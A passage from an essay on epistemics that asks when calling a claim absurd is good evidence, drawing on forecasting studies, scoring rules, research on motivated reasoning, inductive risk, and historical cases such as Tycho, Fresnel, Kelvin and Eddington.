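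Alexander thinks a writer can stop at the first assumption readers accept. For people thinking alone, he offers only what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. They can keep a record of their predictions, and if a third of the things they gave a 1% chance come true, they are dismissing claims too early. They can reconsider when someone they trust challenges them. They can also occasionally investigate something they feel sure about, so that somebody eventually catches the mistakes everyone shares.

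Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim came up. If a person wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, they can dismiss the idea. Neom deserves more thought because the Saudi government has put $500 billion behind it, and a critic has to explain why it would do that for an impossible project. Alexander's explanation is partly that people are afraid to disagree with their king. This is the most useful of his suggestions, because it treats the fact that people make the claim as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. It is also easy to abuse, as Alexander admits, because a critic can nearly always think of a discreditable motive.

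### When intuition deserves trust

Keeping a record of predictions works only if the results arrive soon enough to learn from. Timely feedback is also central to Kahneman and Klein's account of expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career finding flaws in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular, so that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

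One of their examples is nurses who look after sick newborns. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detected it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature.

People can feel just as certain when neither condition holds. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt no less sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels. People who dismiss a claim as absurd also seldom go back to find out whether it was true.

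Kahneman and Klein credit experts with skill at noticing when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. A good doctor who sees such a case starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis. So an expert who finds a claim absurd is probably right that it is unusual, but may have no special ability to tell whether it is false.

Falling objects meet both conditions. Everyone has dropped thousands of things and immediately seen what happened, so a report that a stone floated across a kitchen should get very low credence. That experience is a poor guide to how objects behave in orbit, where few people have had any practice.

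The inside of a star is as regular as a kitchen because the same physical laws apply in both, but in the 1930s nobody had any feedback about what happens to a star above Chandrasekhar's limit. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists astronomers and physicists among the professions with real expertise, but they add that expertise in one task often does not extend to another, even within the same profession. Eddington knew a great deal about ordinary stars but had no practice with endlessly collapsing ones. His feeling that they were absurd was therefore weak evidence, and calculation was a better guide because the physics was regular.

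Events fifty years ahead usually meet neither condition. Many familiar patterns change in that time, and a forecaster can check only one round of such predictions in a career. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting had almost no useful cues.

### Scoring the word "absurd"

Yudkowsky went further and claimed that, over the last few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know" and spread their credence evenly over the possibilities ("maximum entropy").

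Testing this requires a way to score credences. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives a claim probability p gets a penalty of −ln(p) if it comes true and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who says 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 either way. Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating their real credence.

| Probability given | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | 50% does better if more than this share come true |
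|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 27% |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 10% |

The last column comes from comparing average penalties. If a share q of absurd-sounding claims come true, the average penalty for giving each of them 1% is 4.61q + 0.01(1 − q). This exceeds 0.69, the penalty for giving each of them 50%, only when q is above about 15%. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the threshold is about 25%.

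Doing better than a forecast of 50% is not much of an achievement, though. If one absurd-sounding claim in ten comes true, giving them all 1% produces an average loss of 0.47 per claim, which is better than the 0.69 from giving them all 50%, but giving them all 10% reduces the loss to 0.33. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar point: the forecaster loses far more on the one miss than they gain by being so dismissive of the other nine. So the feeling of absurdity can be informative even when "absurd" is much too strong a word.

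Not knowing whether a claim is true does not always mean giving it a 50% chance. Suppose someone in 1900 had named twenty small towns and asked whether each would be the world's largest city in 2000. At most one could be, so a person who considered them equally likely could give each no more than a 5% chance. Comparing absurdity with a 50% guess makes more sense for a broad claim, such as that people would reach the moon by 2000.

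Another reader questioned the evidence for Yudkowsky's claim because it covered only absurd-sounding things that went on to happen. Calling things absurd obviously did badly on such a highly selected sample. If people in 1900 had found 1,000 predictions absurd and 50 had come true, someone could fill a book about the short-sightedness of the past with those 50. But only 5% of the predictions would have come true, so assigning each a 1% probability would have been much more accurate than assigning each 50%. Histories of science can mislead through the same kind of selection.

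### Forecasts that researchers have scored

A fair test would use claims that people had recorded as absurd before anyone knew how they would turn out. None of the main studies of forecasting did quite this. The closest is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, mostly about the following few years. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen. At that rate, giving each of these events a 1% probability would have earned almost the same average logarithmic penalty as giving it 50%, about 0.7. Giving each 15% would have reduced the penalty to 0.42, so the experts' doubts were informative, but 1% would have been far too low.

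But few of these events would have sounded absurd, because Tetlock's questions offered three reasonable outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Collins's blog review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's criticism that the questions left out absurd options, such as growth of a million per cent. Including them would have given the experts many easy successes and lowered the 15% figure.

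Tetlock had also collected 25-year forecasts, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear changes and 23% of the border changes happened. The table compares the forecasters' average penalties with those for some simple rules.

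| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every change | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% for every change | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| The true rate for every change | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Generalists | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Specialists | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Giving every case a 1% chance would have been more accurate than giving each 50% for nuclear weapons, but much less accurate for borders. The forecasters beat both rules, though they spent only about a minute on each country. The nuclear specialists also did much better than someone who knew the true rate in advance, so Kahneman and Klein were too pessimistic about long-term political forecasts. Specialists had no such advantage on borders, possibly because the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood. In 1997 one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea, expecting nationalism there to outweigh sanctions, and India, Pakistan and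 North Korea all went on to test weapons. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects and plausible candidates to give forecasters a fair chance, so these results are weak evidence about claims that sound absurd.

Predictions about technology are more likely than other predictions to sound absurd. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did no better than predictions of change, which is surprising if familiarity is a good guide to the future. But people who publish a prediction of change usually have a reason for it, so Wise's sample probably left out most of the changes that would have seemed ridiculous.

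In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had experts judge the list. They rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. The successes included widespread use of computers in business, and the failures included human hibernation. Muehlhauser (2017) puts the overall figure at about 45%. At that rate, giving every innovation a 1% probability would have brought a penalty of 2.08 per claim, three times the penalty for 50%. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener expected 90% or more to come true, but giving every innovation 90% would have brought a penalty of 1.31, which is also worse than the penalty for 50%. He adds that nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same innovations,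 so it is hard to know how surprising they seemed.

Other collections give very different rates. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. Dan Luu, who took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, rated only 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions and 3% of Michio Kaku's as accurate. Giving every prediction a 1% chance of coming true would have been more accurate than giving each a 50% chance for Kurzweil and Kaku, but badly wrong for Wells.

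Some of this variation comes from the scoring. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that three science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century "weren't great, but weren't terrible" at prediction. When Karnofsky (2022) discussed their record in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, a reader objected that one prediction had been marked wrong, Robert Heinlein's 1949 claim that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961.

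Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence and found little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and we can seldom tell how hard their predictions were to get right. He also commissioned Mullins to check at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but found those results hard to learn from too.

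So nobody has shown that calling predictions absurd does worse than ignorance, or that it does better. The share of predictions that came true ranges from 3% to 80%, depending on who made them, what they were about and who scored them. Someone who knows only that a prediction sounds absurd can't tell which rate applies, and has to ask where it came from, as Alexander suggests. A probability of 1% may be much too high for a claim picked at random from everything people could imagine, but sounding absurd is a poor reason to go that low when the claim comes from people whose earlier predictions in the same field often came true.

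## Implications that are unwelcome rather than improbable

People also reject claims because the claims would be terrible if true. In 1980 the English judge Lord Denning ruled on a lawsuit by six men serving life sentences for the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings. The men said police officers had beaten them in custody. Denning reasoned that if they won, the police would be guilty of perjury and violence, and the convictions would be wrong. He called this "such an appalling vista" that the lawsuit should go no further. In 1991 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions.

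Denning may have meant that so many officers were unlikely to have lied. That would have been a reason to doubt that they had, but not to refuse to hear the evidence. Or he may have meant that it would be dreadful if they had lied. In that case his argument would be an appeal to consequences, which fails because police perjury could be dreadful and still have happened.

### When a wish is evidence

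Wanting a claim to be false is evidence against it only if people are more likely to want this when the claim is false. Patients with a lump hope it isn't cancer, but those who have cancer hope so just as much as those who don't. The hope therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change a patient's credence. PeerInfinity writes in *Motivated Skepticism*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, that feelings about a claim are not *generally* evidence about its truth, though there are exceptions.

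Wanting an outcome can be evidence about whether it will happen, because the wish can affect the outcome. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) gives the example of a runner who wants to win a race and so trains harder. A wish can also have the same cause as the outcome. A voter may dislike a candidate because of a bribery scandal that also makes the candidate likely to lose. But if the voter has already taken the scandal into account when judging the candidate's chances, the dislike is no further evidence of a loss.

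Bad outcomes may also be rare because people work to prevent them. Suppose one airliner in 1,000 develops a dangerous crack each year, and inspectors miss one crack in 1,000. Then only one airliner in a million flies with an undetected crack. A passenger who doesn't know these figures can still reason that airlines must try hard to prevent crashes because a crash would be so bad. This is a good argument when someone understands the danger and can act on it. It gives no reassurance about the death of the sun, and little about a danger so new that nobody inspects for it.

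Dismissing an unwelcome implication as improbable can also weaken the safeguard that makes it improbable. If Denning had argued that false confessions are rare because courts detect them, that would have been a poor reason to stop the lawsuit, since a court can detect them only by hearing the evidence.

Theories about what is good or right are the other main exception. If such a theory implies that something terrible is good, many philosophers count this against it, as they do with the repugnant conclusion. But suppose a moral theory implies that well-off people must give away half their income. A judgment that morality does not demand so much might be evidence against the theory, but a well-off person's reluctance to give up the money is not.

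### Doubting bad news

Psychologists call it motivated scepticism when people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested for it in 1992, in experiments described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants were told they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

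In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from a series of cards and could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The cards strongly suggested that he was unintelligent. People who liked the student turned over more cards before stopping than people who disliked him.

The longer wait for the strip may have been partly reasonable, because the bad result was probably also the more surprising one. Suppose someone thinks they have a 5% chance of having the deficiency, and the test is right nine times in ten whether or not they have it. After a bad result, they should be only 32% confident that they have it, and after a good result, 0.6%. The bad result leaves much more doubt, so it is more worth checking.

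Repeating a test only after a bad result can still mislead people. If they believe whatever the second test shows, 19% of those with the deficiency will end up reassured, compared with 10% if everyone took one test, although false alarms among healthy people fall from 10% to 1%. The mistake is to ignore the first result. One bad and one good result from equally accurate, independent tests cancel out, so the person's chance of having the deficiency is back to the original 5%.

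Surprise can make people doubt good news too. Gamp and Renner (2016), in *Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback*, gave people a questionnaire about an invented illness and then told them, at random, that their risk of developing it within ten years was 28% or 38%. Among those told 28% in the first study, which had 187 participants, people who had expected a higher figure later rated their risk at 4.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, while people who had expected a lower one rated it at 2.62. A second study, with 565 participants, also found that unexpected good news was less reassuring. These results show that researchers need to separate what people want from what they expect. They don't show a bias, because it is reasonable to keep some of one's earlier opinion after a single questionnaire.

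Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, did this before the 2016 US presidential election, when many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win. They recruited 900 Americans online. About half expected their preferred candidate to win, and the other half expected that candidate to lose. Participants moved a slider between the two names to show who they thought would win and how confident they were. They were then randomly assigned to read about polls suggesting either that Clinton would win or that Trump would, and moved the slider again.

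Among the 811 people in the analysis, those who read welcome polls moved further towards them than those who read unwelcome ones, whichever candidate they had expected to win. They also moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectations, which is the opposite of what psychologists call confirmation bias. Much of this second effect came from people who were already almost certain and so could hardly become more confident. The researchers therefore looked separately at the 370 people who had been less sure to begin with:

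| Polls | Median movement towards them, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Welcome | 3.1 |
| Unwelcome | 0.7 |
| Matched expectations | 1.8 |
| Contradicted expectations | 2.0 |

The difference between welcome and unwelcome polls was much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between expected and unexpected polls could have been. A gap of 2.4 points on a 100-point scale is small, but no one's views changed much in response to the polls.

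Even this experiment doesn't prove that the wish caused the difference, because the researchers could assign polls at random but not preferences. Supporters of the two candidates may have trusted different sources. Someone who thinks the press favours Clinton, for example, should find a press report that Trump is ahead more convincing. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that research on attitudes to climate change has the same weakness. People may be rejecting what they don't want to hear, but the results fit equally well if they want to be accurate and disagree about whom to trust.

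In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate preferences from beliefs in four studies with 4,010 participants. Partisans judged the quality of politically relevant research, some without seeing the findings. Both their preferences and their prior beliefs affected their judgments, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025).

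Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that researchers have replicated the basic effect many times with different methods, but they would like more systematic replications of the core findings. They also report a continuing dispute over whether a related result, that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad, is a statistical artefact. They point out a limit to the Bayesian defence: judging new evidence by one's existing beliefs is only as reasonable as the way one formed those beliefs. Someone who has spent years choosing newspapers they find agreeable will find unwelcome evidence improbable, partly because of what they wanted to read.

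The evidence that wishes distort predictions is weaker than most people assume. Before the 1932 US election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Herbert Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. But as Krizan and Windschitl point out, people may also come to prefer a candidate because they expect him to win. Their review of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was found thin and mixed evidence. They suggest that people are less optimistic when events will soon show whether they were right, because they fear being wrong or disappointed. If so, wishes should have more influence on beliefs about the distant future, which won't be tested soon.

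### Doubting a claim and declining to act on it

If an outcome would be bad, that can be a good reason to demand more evidence before acting. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner compared two factory tests. One checks that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other checks that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so the tester should be much surer before accepting the drug than before accepting the buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

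Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner concluded that scientists have to make moral judgments as part of their work, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they must decide how much evidence is enough. One objection is that scientists could just report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 0.95 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which raises the same problem. This reply is weak, because a gambler can bet at odds of 19 to 1 without first accepting any hypothesis about the odds.

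In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists have to give advice in a form that a government can use. For example, if an adviser may say only "likely" or "very likely", and her credence falls near the boundary, she may reasonably choose between them by considering which mistake would do more harm. But her credence should stay the same.

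The same reasoning can require people to act on a claim they think is probably false. Suppose a new geological model implies that the dam above a small town will fail in this week's rain, and the town's engineers give this a credence of 5%. Evacuating would cost £2 million, and a failure with everyone still at home would cost the equivalent of £100 million. In millions of pounds, the costs are:

| Choice | Dam fails (5%) | Dam holds (95%) | Expected cost |
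|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a dam failure would do so much harm that evacuating the town is worthwhile whenever the probability of failure is above 2%. The town should then evacuate even if the engineers are 95% sure that the dam will hold. Similarly, a drug tester may keep a drug off the market until she has more evidence that it is safe, even if she thinks it is probably harmless.

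If evacuating the town cost £20 million, the threshold for evacuating would be 20% and people should stay at home, but they would have no more reason than before to think the dam was safe. A mayor who rejects the model because the town can't afford to evacuate has given, at most, a reason not to evacuate.

Asking for more evidence is also an action with its own costs. If an inspection could show in time whether the dam would fail, the town would have to evacuate only if failure was coming. This would reduce the expected cost of evacuation from £2 million to £0.1 million, so the inspection would be worth up to £1.9 million. But if the inspection finished too late for anyone to get out, waiting for it would cost as much as staying.

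### When bad news attracts belief

People can also move from "we should prepare for this" to "this will happen". *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) models how this might happen. In the model, people work out how probable each hypothesis is, then unconsciously adopt the belief with the highest expected value. In one example, a person gives climate change a probability of 0.2. Believing in it is worth 10 to them if it is real and 2 if it isn't, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If believing that it is a hoax is worth only 2, the person ends up believing in climate change despite having considered it only 20% likely. With other values, such as those of an oil executive with profits to lose, the model produces disbelief instead.

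Rigoli presents this as a theory of how people think, but does not claim to have settled whether it is correct. Using it to form credences would be a mistake, since the person in the example could prepare for climate change and still say that it was 20% likely.

Fear and jealousy may have a similar effect. Bioethics Today's *Twisted Self-Deception* discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of people who deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true. A jealous husband, for instance, notices only the evidence that his wife is unfaithful, although most evidence suggests she isn't. Fear could likewise lead a patient to notice only signs of disease.

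An alarming claim can also be welcome to people who have staked their reputation on it. Tappin and colleagues describe a study in which people received new estimates of future warming. Those who doubted that humans were changing the climate revised their beliefs more when the news was better than they had expected, while firm believers revised theirs more when it was worse. Tappin and colleagues suggest that some of these believers welcomed bad news because it vindicated them. A prediction of disaster may therefore be unwelcome to those who hear it but not to those who make it, and both groups have a motive to misjudge the evidence.

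People who notice that they want a claim to be false can judge the evidence before learning which side it favours, as some of Celniker and Ditto's participants did. This is fairly easy to arrange for a new study, but much harder for an argument whose conclusion everybody already knows. It is better than raising their confidence in the claim to compensate, because wanting a claim to be false is no more evidence for it than against it.

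## Theories that were true despite implications thought absurd

Tycho Brahe, Lord Kelvin, Arthur Eddington and Albert Einstein each objected to a theory because of what it implied. By most accounts, Siméon Denis Poisson did too. All five theories survived. Because these cases were picked for their outcome, they can't show how often such objections fail. They are still worth comparing because the five were some of the best scientists of their time and objected on very different grounds.

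### Copernicus and the giant stars

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun once a year. If it does, each star should seem to shift slightly over six months, because we see it from opposite sides of the Earth's orbit. Nobody could detect this shift, called annual parallax. Copernicus concluded that the stars must be too far away for the shift to be visible.

Tycho, a Danish astronomer with the best instruments of the sixteenth century, could measure a star's position to within about a minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree. He had also measured how wide the stars looked. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, explains why the two measurements together were a problem for Copernicus's theory. A star's yearly shift equals the angle that the Earth's orbit would span as seen from that star. If the orbit spans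 less than one minute as seen from a bright star, and that star spans two minutes as seen from Earth, the star must be more than twice as wide as the orbit.

A shift of one minute of arc would put the stars almost 7,000 times as far away as the Sun. If the Earth did not move, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn. The table compares the star sizes implied by Tycho's measurements, in multiples of the Sun's diameter.

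| Star | Apparent diameter (seconds of arc) | Size if just beyond Saturn | Size if Copernicus was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 120 | 0.8 | 440 |
| Middling | 65 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Barely visible | 20 | 0.1 | 74 |

Tycho preferred his own system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. The Sun, Moon and planets would look the same in his system as in Copernicus's, so observing them could not show which was right. Galileo later discovered that Venus has phases like the Moon's, but this fitted both systems. The physics of the time also favored Tycho's system, since nobody could yet explain how something as heavy as the Earth could fly through space without its inhabitants noticing.

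The German astronomer Christoph Rothmann, a Copernican, argued that a star as big as the Earth's orbit was not absurd, since it would still be nothing compared with an infinite Creator. Tycho answered that nature is well proportioned, like the human body. Both arguments are weak, because Rothmann's would justify a star of any size and Tycho had no evidence that the heavens are proportioned like a body.

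Johannes Kepler had a better reply, which Graney describes in *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019). Kepler accepted that every visible star was wider than the Earth's orbit, but he pointed out that a stationary Earth had incredible implications too. If the whole sky turns round the Earth every day, Saturn must move about 7,500 times faster than it does in Copernicus's theory. Kepler found it easier to believe in huge stars at rest than in a small body moving that fast.

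Early telescopes did not help the Copernicans, because they revealed no parallax and showed the stars as discs, smaller than Tycho's but still measurable. When the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli examined 126 arguments for and against Copernicus in 1651, he considered star sizes one of the few decisive ones. But the discs were an illusion caused, according to *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012), by diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through the telescope's opening.

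Jeremiah Horrocks had already found a sign that stars are much narrower than they appear, in observations printed soon after Riccioli's book. He watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster. The Moon takes about an hour to move its own width, so a star a fifteenth as wide should take about four minutes to disappear behind it. Instead, each star vanished instantly. In 1674 Robert Hooke reported that a star he had observed by day through a long telescope looked like a tiny white point, and he offered this as an answer to Riccioli.

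Newton's physics then explained how the Earth could move, and in 1729 James Bradley reported a yearly change in the stars' apparent positions caused by the Earth's speed. Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838. Even the nearest stars are about 270,000 times as far away as the Sun, about forty times the distance Tycho had thought absurd.

Copernicus's theory had the strange but true implication that the stars are enormously far away. It implied that they are also enormous only if they are as wide as they look. Tycho died before the telescope was invented, and he had no particular reason to doubt what every careful observer saw. He could perhaps have tested a bright star's width by timing its disappearance behind the Moon with the naked eye, but only if he had thought to question that width.

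### Fresnel's bright spot

In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy of Sciences competition on diffraction with a theory that treated light as a wave. Poisson, one of the judges, thought that light consisted of particles. He worked out that, on Fresnel's theory, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre.

In *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*, Leconte reconstructs a simple proof that Fresnel later gave. Fresnel divided the wave passing the disc into rings, each half a wavelength farther from the centre of the shadow than the ring inside it. Waves half a wavelength out of step cancel, so half of each ring's vibration cancels against the ring inside it and the other half against the ring outside. The innermost ring, at the edge of the disc, has no ring inside it, so half of its vibration survives. The same argument applies to an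 unobstructed beam, so the centre of the shadow should be as bright as if the disc weren't there.

In the popular version of the story, which Big Think's *A 200 year old lesson* repeats, Poisson declared this absurd and the wave theory false. Another judge, François Arago, then did the experiment and found the spot. (Two astronomers, Joseph-Nicolas Delisle and Giacomo Maraldi, had seen such a spot a century earlier, but their observations had been of little interest to anyone since.)

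The particle theory of light had real support, since it explained reflection, refraction, and the sharp shadows that had troubled supporters of the wave theory since Newton's time. But everyday shadows were poor evidence against the bright spot that Fresnel's wave theory predicted at the center of a shadow. His theory implied that the spot would be visible only behind something small and very nearly round, so ordinary shadows would look the same whether he was right or wrong.

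The story also exaggerates what the experiment achieved. Leconte reports John Worrall's suggestion that the spot may not have counted for much as confirmation at the time. Fresnel won the prize, but the judges were at least as impressed by how closely his formulas matched his measurements of the bright and dark bands beside straight-edged objects, and Poisson went on defending the particle theory of light. Historians dispute this reading. *State of the field*, a review of research on novel predictions, cites Ronald Giere for the opposing view and notes that it is hard to tell whether scientists gave such predictions special credit.

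If Worrall is right, the judges may still have been reasonable. Suppose a judge thought there was only a 1% chance of seeing a spot if Fresnel's formulas were wrong. If the judge had given the formulas a credence of 20%, seeing the spot should have raised it to 96%. But if the measurements beside straight edges had already raised it to 95%, seeing the spot could add only about five percentage points.

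A judge could also accept Fresnel's formulas without accepting that light is a wave. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance and must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts John Stuart Mill's reply that such successes impress mainly the ignorant. Fresnel's case shows that Whewell went too far. Fresnel took the brightness of light to depend on the speed of particles in an invisible medium, the ether, and physicists later concluded that there is no ether. His successful prediction was good evidence that light behaves like a wave, but much weaker evidence about what the wave consists of.

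Most physicists accepted Fresnel's wave theory of light over the next two decades, as it explained more phenomena. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory implied and contrary to the particle theory.

### Darwin and the age of the Earth

Charles Darwin faced an objection with much better support. Natural selection works slowly, so his theory implied that life had probably existed for an extremely long time. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859) he calculated that the Weald, a region of southern England, had taken 300 million years to erode. He dropped this figure within two years, but he still needed a very old Earth.

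William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun could not have been shining for so long. His argument came from the laws of thermodynamics, which he had helped to formulate. A body that gives out heat must have a store of energy, which must eventually run out. James's *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846-1862* shows that Kelvin did not develop this argument to attack Darwin.

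In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin applied the same principle to the planet. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth, by about 1°F for every 50 feet, so the Earth must be losing heat. Kelvin supposed that it had begun as solid rock at a uniform 7,000°F, just after solidifying, and had cooled from the surface inwards ever since. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth. If T is the starting temperature, G the present rise in temperature per foot, and κ a measure of how readily heat spreads through rock, then

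age = T² / (πκG²).

With κ at 400 square feet per year, this gives about 98 million years. Kelvin admitted that scientists knew little about how rock behaves at high temperatures, and he allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

Kelvin also calculated how long the Sun could have been shining. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains that the only plausible source he knew for the Sun's heat was the energy released when gravity pulled its material together, which could have lasted 100 million years at most. This result agreed with his estimate of the Earth's age, which made him more confident, and he later lowered the estimate for the Earth to about 20 million years. But the calculations were not fully independent, because both assumed that no unknown source of energy existed.

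Darwin took the objection seriously, and in a letter to A. R. Wallace of 14 April 1869 he called Kelvin's views "one of my sorest troubles". According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin letters 1869*, the geologist James Croll told him that Kelvin's method would work with proper data but that nobody had such data yet. Darwin added more evidence of slow erosion to the next edition of his book but did not challenge the estimate directly. Thomas Huxley, his ally, argued that if the Earth was younger than geologists thought, naturalists would only have to conclude that species had changed faster. This was fair, since natural selection implies no exact timetable, though the argument would have become harder to defend if the Earth was 20 million years old rather than 400 million.

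Geologists had independent evidence for an old Earth in the thickness of sedimentary rocks and how slowly sediment builds up. *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* describes their opposition to Kelvin as virtually unanimous. Yet some had claimed far too much time. In 1867 Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he could suggest no limit to geological time and that ten billion years was possible, which is more than twice the Earth's actual age of about 4.5 billion. By the end of the century, Kelvin's criticism had helped persuade geologists that the Earth has a finite age and that they should try to measure it.

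In 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry identified the mistake in the cooling calculation, which assumed that heat moves through the Earth only by conduction, as it does through a solid. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, hot material rises and keeps the rock near the surface warm. Perry calculated that with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed interior, the temperatures in mines were consistent with an age of up to two or three billion years.

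Kelvin knew from the tides that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry answered that a material can be rigid for hours and still flow over millions of years, and reminded him of cobbler's wax, which Kelvin used in a favourite demonstration. The wax seemed solid to the touch, but bullets sank through a layer of it over several months. Kelvin missed the point. His published reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, disputed Perry's separate suggestion that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock.

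Including the heat from radioactive rocks would barely have changed Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age, according to American Scientist, although many people believe that the discovery of radioactivity refuted it. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so, and the radioactive material there produces too little to matter. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees that Kelvin's main error was to neglect every way for heat to escape except conduction. Radioactivity settled the dispute by allowing geologists to date rocks directly. For the Sun, Kelvin did miss a source of energy, the fusion of hydrogen into helium.

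### Eddington and the collapsing star

Kelvin had a calculation and wrongly trusted its assumptions. Eddington had no calculation against Chandrasekhar's mass limit until he went looking for one.

The limit arises from the balance between gravity and the pressure of electrons. In a star of mass M and radius R, the pressure needed to resist gravity is proportional to M²/R⁴, and density is proportional to M/R³. In a low-mass white dwarf, the electrons' pressure is proportional to density to the power 5/3, and therefore to M^(5/3)/R⁵. As the star shrinks, this pressure grows faster than the pressure needed to resist gravity, so the shrinking stops.

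In a heavier white dwarf, the electrons are packed so tightly that many of them move at close to the speed of light. Squeezing them further can hardly make them faster, so their pressure grows only as density to the power 4/3, or M^(4/3)/R⁴ for a star of mass M and radius R. The pressure needed to resist gravity grows as M²/R⁴. Because both depend on the radius in the same way, shrinking no longer helps the electrons support the star. Since M² grows faster than M^(4/3), there must be a mass above which they can't hold it up at any size.

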